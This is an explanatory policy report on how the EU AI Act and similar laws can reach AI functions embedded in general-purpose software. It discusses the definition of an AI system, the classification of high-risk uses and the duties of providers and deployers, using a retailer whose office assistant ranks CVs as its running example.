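# Can regulation target AI use when AI is built into general-purpose software?

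## How AI enters ordinary software, and what a law can attach to

Embedded AI is an AI function built into a product or service that also does other things. Word processors now draft paragraphs, search engines put a written summary above their links, recruitment platforms rank applicants, and hospital scanners mark suspicious areas on an image. Customers get the AI as part of a product they wanted, or already had, for a broader purpose.

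A rule aimed at AI is harder to picture when the AI is one of hundreds of features in a program a company has had for years than when it is a separate tool the company chooses, buys and installs for one stated task. Lawmakers then have to specify which software the law covers, which uses matter and who is responsible for them, and some authority has to be able to find those uses.

A retailer with a few hundred staff might pay for an ordinary office suite of email, documents and spreadsheets, to which the software company later adds an AI assistant. Nobody at the retailer chose the assistant with recruitment in mind, but an HR officer with ninety CVs in a folder can ask it for the ten best candidates.

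### From the model to the decision

The retailer's assistant is built on an AI model, the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. Office assistants normally use a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and work inside many different systems. A model is little more than a very large file of numbers. Before anyone can use it, a developer has to add an interface, standing instructions, a way to fetch the user's documents, and filters on the model's output. The model and this surrounding software together form an AI system. The retailer's assistant is a general-purpose AI system because it can do tasks as different as translating a letter and ranking CVs.

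A feature is the system as it appears at one place in a program, such as a "summarise" button above an email. The same system may supply dozens of features, and a single feature may use more than one model. Features are part of a product, which has a name, a price and a contract. The next layer is the decision, such as whether to interview a job applicant, and it is the only layer the applicant sees.

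The borders between these layers are not always clear. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *The EU AI Act* (2026), complains that regulators have given no clear guidance on where one AI system stops and the next begins. Knowledge is also divided between the layers, since the model's developer does not normally see the CVs and the retailer does not know how the model was trained. So a duty at one layer can depend on work at another. For example, EU law requires the company behind an AI system to mark the content the system generates, but puts no such duty on the company behind the model. Slaughter and May reports that system companies are pressing model developers for marking tools anyway. One reason is that an advanced way of marking plain text works by influencing the model's choice of words.

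### Routes into the product

The simplest way to add AI to a program is to call somebody else's model. The program sends text or an image over the internet to the model developer's servers and displays the answer as if it were its own. The software company needs no model or specialist hardware of its own, but it gives up some control, because the model developer can change the model while the program's code stays the same.

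Other features arrive because the vendor switches them on. Office Watch's *Clippy at 30* (2026), an irritated piece from an independent newsletter on Microsoft Office, describes Microsoft's Copilot assistant "popping up in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook" without users asking for it. Vendors can also remove features. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026), Microsoft gave users in its early-access channels barely a month's warning before switching off a worksheet function that let them call the AI from a formula. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in the announcements from a single company event in November. Only 76 of them were generally available immediately, and most of those were for Microsoft's cloud platform, not its office programs. Even so, an office suite that a customer checks in January may well have different features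 by June.

A bundled assistant differs from a single new button because it accepts any request. Customers get it with a subscription they took out for other reasons. Giret (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Consumer Subscriptions Are Transitioning to Shared AI Benefits*, reports that Microsoft is opening its AI features to every member of its Family and Premium plans. The retailer is in the same situation. The software company sells general help with office work, and the HR officer supplies the particular purpose by typing a sentence.

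Some models run on the device itself. *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models small enough to run on a phone, with one to three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with more than 400 billion in the largest models. All the computation happens locally, which protects private messages and saves the software company money. It also means that no request passes through a server where someone could record it. *Less Is More* (2026), an engineering account of putting such a model into a mobile app, explains that the model returns free text of any length, unlike an older image classifier, which returns a label of fixed size. The app must parse and check that text and fit it into its own workings, so the effect of the AI depends on the ordinary code around the model as well as on the model itself.

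Agents are the hardest case to classify. An agent takes a goal and carries out the steps across several programs. For example, it could open the mailbox, save the attached CVs, fill in a spreadsheet of scores and send the rejections. No single program contains the whole use. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026) found that only 7% of businesses using AI used agentic AI, but the phone interviews took place between February and May 2025, so the figure is probably well out of date.

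These routes overlap. The retailer's assistant may be bundled, switched on by the vendor and dependent on another company's model.

Official and research surveys give some idea of scale, though few ask about embedded AI directly. The best figure comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries in search results, while about half used chatbots, so an AI function inside an existing product had reached more people than the separate tool had. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of firms with ten or more employees reported using AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Firms most often got it through free-to-use software and software they bought.

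### What a law can attach to

A legislature that wants to reach the AI in the retailer's office suite can choose among at least six targets:

- The technology: a law can cover all software that works in a certain way, for example any system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
- The model: a law can oblige a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than a set amount of computing power to assess the dangers of that model.
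- The product: a law can forbid the sale of a surgical robot until its maker has shown that the AI inside it meets safety requirements.
- The use: a law can attach duties to the sorting of CVs for recruitment, whichever program does the sorting.
- The decision: a law can entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation from the employer, whether the employer relied on AI, a spreadsheet or a hunch.
- The company: a law can single out firms by their market position, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does with "gatekeepers", platforms with entrenched market power.

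A rule about the technology covers the retailer's assistant all year, even when it corrects the grammar in a delivery notice. A rule about the use covers it only on the afternoon when the retailer uses it on CVs, and someone has to notice that use. Rules for models and for large companies apply to few organisations, which are easy to find but far removed from the decision about the applicant.

A legislature can also write a law that doesn't mention AI. Technology-neutral law attaches duties to conduct or harm, whatever technology is involved, and some people think it is enough. Steven Sinofsky, who formerly ran Microsoft's Windows division, objected to the rush for separate AI rules in *203. Software As Part of Everything Is Regulated…As Part of Everything* (2023), arguing that the law already regulates software as part of whatever it goes into.

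### How the EU AI Act is built

The EU AI Act, a general law on AI, uses several of these targets. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 to regulate AI systems according to their risk. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models, and the final text appeared in July 2024.

The Act bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases.

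The strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems, and software can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product that EU safety law already covers, typically as a safety component. The European Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Or it may serve a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as scoring exams or borrowers, or sorting CVs. The duties include managing risks, writing technical documentation, keeping event logs and providing for human oversight.

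The transparency rules in Article 50 are less demanding. People must know when they are dealing with an AI, and generated content must carry a mark that software can read. Separate rules apply to companies that supply general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk", a category based largely on how much computing power was used to train them. The Act imposes few or no requirements on AI software outside all these groups.

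Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law, defines the two roles that carry most of the duties. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. The software company is the provider of the assistant, and the retailer is its deployer. If the software company bought in the model, the model's developer is also a provider, but only of the model. The Act also covers foreign providers that sell into the EU, and foreign providers and deployers if people in the EU use their systems' output.

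The law also defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Whether using the retailer's assistant on the CVs that afternoon makes it a high-risk system depends heavily on how this definition applies to a tool sold for almost any use.

The Act takes effect in stages. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

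| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for certain generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
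| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended and partly postponed the Act. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) puts its entry into force at 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses would have started. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for those uses and 12 months for regulated products.

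Missing technical standards were one of the reasons. A company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

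The high-risk duties that would matter most to the retailer's applicants do not apply until December 2027. Nobody can breach them before then, so for now any judgement of how they fit embedded AI has to rest on the wording of the Act and the guidance around it.

### Three senses of "target"

Meaningfully targeting an AI use could mean defining the use in law, assigning a responsible party, or detecting breaches. A law may make one of these possible but not another.

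Defining a use means describing it clearly enough that a court, and ideally a shop manager, can tell what it covers. "Sorting CVs for recruitment" describes an activity fairly well, but it becomes less clear once lawmakers must also decide whether the test is the seller's stated purpose or what the buyer actually did.

A law that assigns a duty has to name a party able to perform it. With an office assistant, both the retailer using it and the software company supplying it would struggle to perform a duty to test for bias in hiring. The retailer cannot retrain the model or inspect its training data, and the software company may not know that an HR officer at one of its many customer firms has opened a folder of CVs.

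To detect a breach, an authority, an applicant or the deployer must be able to find out that the use took place. The evidence on this is discouraging, because even firms may not know whether they use AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compared surveys from the end of 2025. One put AI adoption at 18% of US firms, while another found that firms employing 78% of the workforce had adopted it. Allen attributes most of that gap to sampling and the weight of large employers, not to ignorance, but 10 to 11% of respondents in the survey of firms answered that they did not know. Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that when the US Census Bureau changed its question from AI use "in the production of goods and services" to use in "any business function", the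 share of firms reporting use rose from 10% to 17%. Goldschlag also warns that users may not know that their specialised software contains AI, and rewording the question would not reveal that use.

Staff also use AI that their firm has not adopted. The ONS found that 55% of British workers said they used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported any use. The two surveys count different things, but larger firms were also more likely to be unsure of the extent of their own AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) covered 27 critical-infrastructure organisations, and only one, which had blocked the tools early, reported no unapproved use of AI by staff. A retailer's HR department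 is unlikely to monitor AI use more closely than organisations like these.

The people affected know even less. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) reported a January 2025 Gallup poll in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI in it during the previous week, and nearly two-thirds had not realised. Gallup counted everyday products such as navigation apps, which pushes the number up, but an applicant who is refused by email has even fewer clues that AI was involved than someone looking at a map.

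An authority could instead examine the software. *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Android apps. It unpacks the app and extracts the names of code libraries, stored files, programming interfaces and web requests. It then discards those already known to be irrelevant and uses a language model to identify what each remaining one does and whether it is AI. The tool found 242% more apps with AI than the best earlier method, which matched keywords, so a simple search for known names can miss many of them. In tests, its precision and recall were both above 90%. The apps dated from 2019 to 2023, and the researchers favoured ones whose store descriptions suggested AI, so the result doesn't show how common AI is in apps generally.

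Even a perfect scan of this sort shows only what a program can do. It would show that the retailer's office suite contains an assistant, which is already known, and would show the same for every other customer of the software company. Evidence that somebody used the assistant to rank ninety CVs would have to come from the HR officer, or from a record of the requests if the retailer or the software company kept one.

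## Which software counts as an AI system under the EU AI Act

The bans, high-risk duties and transparency rules in the EU AI Act apply only to AI systems. Software outside the definition in Article 3(1) can rank job applicants or score borrowers without being subject to any of those rules, whatever harm it does. A company therefore has to decide whether its software meets the definition before it considers how the software is used.

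The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the definition into seven elements. Most of them exclude very little:

| Wording in Article 3(1) | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Nothing that runs on a computer |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Tools that a person controls by hand throughout |
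| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because learning during use is optional |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Nothing, because every objective is one or the other |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Software that only follows rules people wrote |
| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Almost nothing, because these are only examples |
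| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Almost nothing, because the possibility is enough |

In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, Villalobos-Quesada tests a real medical program against all seven elements of the definition. Four of them (machine, objectives, outputs and influence) would also fit a rule-based spell checker, a tax calculator or an appointment scheduler. Requiring autonomy does little to narrow the definition further. The Commission counts a system as autonomous if it takes what a person types and produces an output that nobody specified exactly. Villalobos-Quesada asks what software would fail that test, since all computers carry out some steps on their own.

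Whether software counts as AI therefore depends mainly on whether it "infers". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, separates AI from software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Commission looks for inference mainly at the stage when developers build the system, and it recognises two kinds of technique. In machine learning, the computer works out a pattern from data, as when a spam filter learns from emails that people have labelled. In logic- and knowledge-based approaches, experts write down facts and rules, and the software reasons from them to a conclusion, as early programs for medical diagnosis did. So software can be AI under the Act even if it has learned nothing from data and never changes after its release.

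### What the Commission leaves outside

The Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025, when the definition began to apply, and issued the final version that July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. They place four kinds of software outside the definition:

- Basic data processing follows explicit instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples are a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month, a spreadsheet without AI functions, and a dashboard that charts sales but doesn't recommend how to improve them.
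- Classical heuristics are rules of thumb that people have programmed. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead through the possible moves and scores each position by a set formula.
- Simple prediction covers software that performs no better than a basic statistical rule, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.
- Aids to mathematical optimisation use machine learning to speed up or approximate an established calculation, for example the behaviour of clouds in a weather simulation.

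The Commission's reasons for excluding basic data processing follow the recital closely. Its reasons for excluding simple prediction and optimisation aids are odder, because it accepts that both may involve machine learning. It excludes simple prediction "due to its performance". For optimisation aids, it suggests that long-established use could indicate that a system does no more than basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) calls that reasoning bizarre and argues that a technique's age should be irrelevant. The objection seems right, because the Commission's indicator, taken literally, would let a technique fall outside the Act simply because it is old.

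The European Commission's guidelines list expert systems and search methods among the techniques that make software AI, yet they exclude a heuristic chess program that works by searching through moves. A developer whose program runs on handwritten rules could therefore cite the guidelines to argue either that it is an AI system or that it isn't.

### Four borderline examples

A spreadsheet formula that adds up a column is the easiest case. A person wrote the rule, the computer carries it out, and the guidelines list spreadsheets without AI functions as an example of basic data processing. But an update has added an assistant to the retailer's spreadsheet program. The formula works as it did before, so whether it is still outside the definition depends on whether "the system" means the formula or the whole program.

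A fixed-rule CV filter might reject anyone without a driving licence or two years' experience in a shop. It closely resembles the Commission's database search, so it falls outside the definition, even though it may reject more applicants than the assistant would. The answer becomes less certain as the number of rules grows. A vendor could collect several hundred rules from experienced recruiters and add software that combines them into a decision on each applicant. That looks like an expert system, which the Commission counts as AI, but the guidelines don't specify when a filter becomes one. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), written on behalf of about 2,500 financial companies, places "classical expert systems" in health insurance outside the definition, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's text.

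The fiercest dispute is over credit scores that use logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome such as default. The lender's staff choose which facts about a borrower to use. The computer then searches the records of past borrowers for the weights that best fit what happened. In an invented example with only one fact, the number of missed payments *m*, the result might be:

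*z* = −2 + 0.8*m*

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

An applicant with no missed payments gets a probability of 12%, and an applicant with two gets 40%. Anyone with a calculator can check this, and the formula stays the same until the lender refits it. But the computer derived the number 0.8 from data, and nobody at the lender chose it.

The finance industry stresses that credit scores come from a fixed formula. In the European Banking Federation's *Understanding Credit Scoring* (2024), seven European associations called such scores "rule-based" and asked lawmakers to say in the recitals that the Act covers regression only in combination with machine learning. Lawmakers did not add this statement. Bertuzzi's *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system* (2025) reports that a dispute between the Commission's own departments over logistic regression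 delayed the guidelines.

The resulting sentence is worded clumsily enough to support two readings. It excludes systems for improving, speeding up or approximating established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The German Banking Industry Committee takes this to exclude regression itself. Villalobos-Quesada thinks it probably excludes only software that helps with the calculation, and ICCL likewise argues that regression used to make decisions about people remains within the Act. This narrower reading fits the Commission's examples better, since they are about making calculations more efficient, and it fits the Commission's view that inference can happen while developers build the system.

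The rest of the test doesn't give a clear answer either. Villalobos-Quesada examined SPIDeRR, a program that uses logistic regression to estimate from an online questionnaire how likely someone is to have a rheumatic disease. It derived its weights during development, but in use it does arithmetic that a person could do by hand. It doesn't seem to match any of the excluded examples, and Villalobos-Quesada reaches no firm conclusion. The status of more elaborate methods is also unclear. The legal newsletter ailawdecoded notes in *What Is an AI System, Actually?* that the guidelines don't mention ridge and lasso regression, variants of ordinary regression that penalise large weights.

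If regression counts as AI, many consumer credit scores will become high-risk systems in December 2027. Otherwise, the Act will require nothing of them. The German committee warned in April 2026 of signs that the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, might extend the definition to common statistical methods. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published a month later, lists among its examples a system that turns a person's income and payment record into a credit score, but the passage on credit doesn't say whether regression is enough to make such software an AI system. Another example, a system for assessing life insurance applications, relies on mortality tables. In the Actuarial Association of Europe's *Consultation Summary EC Guidelines on Classifying High Risk AI Systems* (2026), actuaries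 asked the Commission to confirm that such tables and several standard regression methods are outside the definition.

The Court of Justice may get a chance to clarify the definition. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists as pending a Sofia case between two insurers in which a court expert used software to prepare a report. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes the software as simulating a road accident from data the expert enters. The Sofia court asks whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" can be a high-risk AI system. This wording groups automation with AI, though Article 3(1) is supposed to distinguish them. The Court could avoid ruling on the definition, because the Sofia court also asks whether it may refer questions about rules that do not yet apply.

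A button that summarises an email with a language model is an AI system on any reading of the definition. The model learned from text by predicting what comes next, which the Commission gives as an example of machine learning, and it generates content. Even so, an ordinary summary button would at most come under the transparency rules. It is uncertain, however, whether a score that might lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage is an AI system at all.

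### Feature, application or suite

Article 3(1) doesn't define how much of a product counts as one system. The retailer's office suite contains a summary button, an assistant that can rank CVs, a spreadsheet and a calendar. If each feature is a system, the software company can limit the heavy duties to the features that need them, but it also has a reason to divide its product into very small pieces. If each application is a system, the spreadsheet's old formulas are part of an AI system because the same application includes an assistant. If the whole suite is one system, the calendar is part of an AI system too, and excluding ordinary spreadsheets achieves very little.

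The European Commission's draft of May 2026 comes closest to a test. Under the draft, an AI function is not high-risk if it is "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system, goes into service independently and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The draft applies the same idea to an insurer's AI system that prices health cover and also detects fraud. The whole system is high-risk unless the fraud feature is a distinct system. The example doesn't explain what makes a feature distinct, and a shared model, database or login could each suggest that it isn't.

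The Commission treats AI systems that jointly shape a decision as one system for high-risk purposes, so dividing a product doesn't necessarily let its maker avoid the high-risk rules. For a credit-scoring system with several purposes, it would check compliance only for the high-risk purpose, so a large system need not carry an equally large set of duties. The individual feature therefore looks like the most workable starting point for deciding what counts as a system when AI is embedded in other software. But these rules help only once somebody has found a high-risk use, and a software company can't use them to work out how many AI systems its suite contains.

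Banks and insurers face this problem with software they already run. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reports that financial firms still have trouble mapping their underlying systems, deciding which of them qualify as AI, and finding where each one ends. A later change could also bring a system into scope. The German Banking Industry Committee argues that a stand-alone regression is not AI, but accepts that the same regression could be part of an AI system if other software keeps generating new variables for it and retraining it. To apply that test, a bank would have to trace everything that feeds into the regression's score.

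People in industry also find the classification hard. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) gave 78 employees of one company a web tool for classifying AI systems under the Act. The researchers watched 11 employees apply it to real projects, and the other 67 used it alone. The tool reduced Article 3(1) to a single yes-or-no question, yet participants still struggled with the legal definitions and the scope of the Act. Clear explanations and worked examples helped. The company had more than 100,000 employees, and a retailer with a few hundred is unlikely to find the classification easier.

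### Where the model stops

The boundary between an AI system and the model inside it is no clearer. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models. Most of the official definitions derive from work by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The OECD's later revisions made the ambiguity worse. The EU AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" without defining "AI model".

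Two cases show why it matters whether a problem lies in the model or in the software around it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat app, over obscene output after finding that the parts they had added around the model had elicited it. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the personal data used to train its model, and allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. The data may have remained in the model, since changes to the service could not remove it.

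Sun and colleagues propose that only the trained parameters and their architecture should count as the model. A software company would then change the model if it retrained the parameters on its own data, but only the system if it rewrote its assistant's standing instructions. This distinction is usable for today's neural networks, the only case Sun and colleagues designed it for. It doesn't help determine where the AI system ends and other software begins, because a single button and a whole software suite both consist of a model with other components around it.

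### Broad or narrow

The best argument for a broad definition is that it is hard to evade. If the Act covered neural networks but not regression, a lender could change its method and go on using the same data to refuse the same people. MLex's *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* describes efforts banks have already made to get logistic regression out of the definition as an attempt to escape the law. The banks reply that regression is easier to inspect, and that they already validate, back-test and document their models under financial rules. Moving to a more readable model may indeed help applicants. But the checks the banks list mostly concern whether a model predicts well and whether the bank can trace its results, so a model can pass them all and still be unfair to a group of applicants.

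Because Article 3(1) names no particular technique, its broad definition can also cover new methods without an amendment. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, question the value of this breadth. They argue that common rules make sense for systems that predict things about people, which raise similar concerns in hiring, lending and housing. Generative models are also used to write children's stories and computer code, and these uses often share only technical properties, such as the model's size. Rules that cover them all end up broad and shallow. Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and impacts instead, and some critics would have no AI-specific law at all. The EU Act partly addresses these criticisms, because its high-risk duties already depend largely on use. Even so, those duties apply to a trained CV filter but not to the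 one with fixed rules that does the same job.

Opponents of a broad definition say it covers old statistical methods, and perhaps nearly all software. If any automatic step counts as autonomy and any fitted number counts as inference, very simple programs qualify. Villalobos-Quesada warns that uncertainty about the definition encourages firms to treat simple statistical tools as AI to be safe, and has already seen this happen in an academic research group. The problem grows as vendors add AI assistants to more products, which is one reason to exclude ordinary products. The US government does this with common commercial products when it lists its own AI.

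The usual reply is that being classed as an AI system matters little, because most AI systems have no duties under the Act. That is true for the summary button, but less so for lenders and for life and health insurers, whose everyday work is on the high-risk list and whose older methods may or may not count as AI. The German actuarial association DAV (2026) argues that a clearer definition would let supervisors concentrate on systems that are genuinely risky. But a simple regression can determine who gets a loan, so a definition based on technique would not reliably identify those systems. Villalobos-Quesada raises the possibility of making risk, transparency and explainability part of the test for what the Act covers. Article 3(1) currently includes none of them.

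## A general-purpose office assistant used in hiring

The retailer's assistant is an AI system on any reading of the definition, and sorting CVs for recruitment is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. But the Act classifies most systems before anyone uses them, by the purpose their provider intended, and the software company sold this assistant for general office work. The assistant therefore does not automatically become a high-risk system when the HR officer opens a folder of ninety CVs and asks for the ten best.

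A lawyer would have to work through five provisions to determine the retailer's legal position. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose, and Annex III lists the purposes that make a system high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have a listed purpose but do only minor tasks. Article 25(1)(c) can turn a customer who repurposes a system into its provider, and Article 25(2) governs what the original provider then owes that customer.

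Much of the detail comes from draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, after missing a first deadline in February (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission's summary page for companies, gives 23 July as the end of the consultation. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. None seems to have appeared by early December, so it is too soon to know what the consultation changed. Even the final guidelines will not be binding.

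### The provider's stated purpose

Under Article 3(12), only the provider's own material about a system is evidence of its intended purpose, so nothing the retailer says or does counts. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose that a provider could foresee. In principle, then, a software company can expect HR departments to give CVs to its assistant without intending them to.

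Annex III, point 4(a), makes a system high-risk if its purpose is recruiting or selecting people, for example by targeting job advertisements, filtering applications or evaluating candidates. The European Commission reads the entry broadly. It counts scores, rankings, predictions and judgements in words as evaluation, and it does not require the system to determine who gets the job. It is enough that the output "appreciably influences" the decision, for instance by putting some applicants ahead of others, as picking ten CVs out of ninety plainly does. The entry does not cover an applicant who asks the same assistant to tailor a CV to the retailer's advertisement, because the applicant controls that use and it takes place outside the retailer's selection process.

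A dedicated program for ranking CVs is easy to classify. Its provider sells it for that purpose, so it is high-risk from the day it goes on sale. But the software company has never listed purposes for its office assistant, and the selling point is that customers will think of their own.

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft covers such products. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where the system is capable of the uses and the provider could reasonably foresee them. A disclaimer does not help if the rest of the presentation contradicts it. For example, if the software company's terms of service forbid using the assistant for recruitment, but its website shows a manager using it to draw up a shortlist, the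 terms would not exclude that use. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and the same in all the company's materials.

Paragraph 12 is broad because almost any modern assistant can rank CVs, and anyone who sells one can foresee that customers will try it. A general-purpose assistant is therefore high-risk unless its provider excludes the listed uses. This is close to classifying software by what it can do, although Article 3(12) refers to what the provider intends. The European Commission is less strict about software for assessing business tenders. In a footnote, it explains that such software is not high-risk merely because it is "theoretically capable" of choosing between self-employed people. Presumably the difference is that tender software, unlike an office assistant, has a specific purpose.

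The HR officer still reads the ten CVs and makes the choice, but the Commission says in paragraphs 70 and 71 that this does not by itself take the system out of the high-risk category. A person's involvement does not change what a system is for, and human oversight is one of the duties that high-risk status imposes. The officer's role can matter under Article 6(3), but only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

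### Exemptions for minor tasks

A provider can exempt a system with a listed purpose if the system meets one of four conditions. Each condition is meant to cover systems that do not materially influence the decision.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example from the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Scheduling interviews, or checking an applicant's bar membership against the official register |
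| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in work that a person has finished |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Auditing past hiring decisions with anonymised data |
| (d) A preparatory task | Converting CVs to another file format, or sorting degrees into standard categories |

Meeting one condition is enough, and the provider need not show separately that the system is harmless. But the European Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. Providers apply the exemption themselves. They must write down their reasoning before they put the system on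 the market, and they must enter the system in an EU database, where employers can look it up. If the exemption applies, neither the provider nor the deployer has any of the high-risk duties.

Even the Commission's draft blurs the line between the conditions. The Commission would exempt a system that extracts information from CVs and files it in a database for recruiters to search. It calls this a narrow procedural task but cites letter (d), which covers preparatory tasks. The mistake matters little because either condition is enough for an exemption.

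Profiling matters much more in hiring, because a system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. AI systems always process data automatically and CVs consist of personal data, so a system that processes CVs is profiling if it evaluates the applicants. Choosing the ten best applicants is profiling, but sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily, since it involves no prediction or judgement. The draft includes a less obvious case, a system that checks recruiters' past decisions for consistency and assesses the recruiters' own characteristics in the process. The check alone might be exempt, but assessing the recruiters makes it profiling.

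The Commission's rule against dividing up a system, in paragraphs 75 and 76 of the draft, also limits these exemptions. Suppose one module extracts the facts from each CV, another compares them with the job description, and a third sorts the results. The first module loses any exemption it would have had alone, because its output is used in the ranking. An interview scheduler that runs after the HR officer has chosen the shortlist would probably keep its exemption.

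### When the customer becomes the provider

The customer's choices can also make a system high-risk. Under Article 25(1)(c), as published on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, any deployer or other third party counts as the provider if it modifies the intended purpose of a system already on the market, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that a system not classified as high-risk becomes high-risk. It can modify the purpose without changing the code.

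This would be a drastic change for a retailer with a few hundred staff. The retailer would take on a provider's duties for high-risk systems, including a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. These duties suit a company that built the system and knows how it works.

The retailer would therefore need the software company's help, which Article 25(2) covers. The software company stops being the provider "of that specific AI system", though it presumably remains the provider of the assistant for everyone else. It has to cooperate with the retailer, and since the Digital Omnibus, Article 25(2) has specified that this includes providing documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing.

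The paragraph does not apply, however, if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Taken literally, this exception would make the whole paragraph inapplicable, including the sentence that ends the software company's role as provider. But the rest of the exception mentions only cooperation and documents, so lawmakers probably meant to release the company only from those duties. On that reading, the retailer would be the sole provider of a system it did not build, with no right under Article 25(2) to help from the company that did.

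Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds several gaps here. The Act does not specify where or in what form the company must state its restriction, and it is unclear whether the company must back the restriction with technical safeguards. Article 25(4), on written agreements with suppliers, has no matching exemption, so a company that has excluded high-risk uses might still have to help if its assistant becomes a component of someone else's hiring system. The Act also does not appear to require the customer to tell the company about the new purpose, and a company with thousands of customers may have no practical way of finding out.

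### Four ways of using the assistant

The answers below assume that the software company has clearly excluded use in hiring in all its materials. If it has not, paragraph 12 would make the assistant high-risk from the start, the software company would be its provider, and the retailer would be only a deployer unless it built something of its own.

| What happens at the retailer | Is it high-risk? | Who is the provider? | Which rule decides? |
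|---|---|---|---|
| HR staff summarise CVs | Probably not, if the summaries only restate facts | Software company | Article 6(3) |
| HR staff ask for comparisons that judge candidates | Only if the retailer has changed the assistant's purpose | Retailer if it has, otherwise software company | Article 25(1)(c) |
| The retailer builds a ranking tool on the assistant | Yes | Retailer | Article 25(1)(c) |
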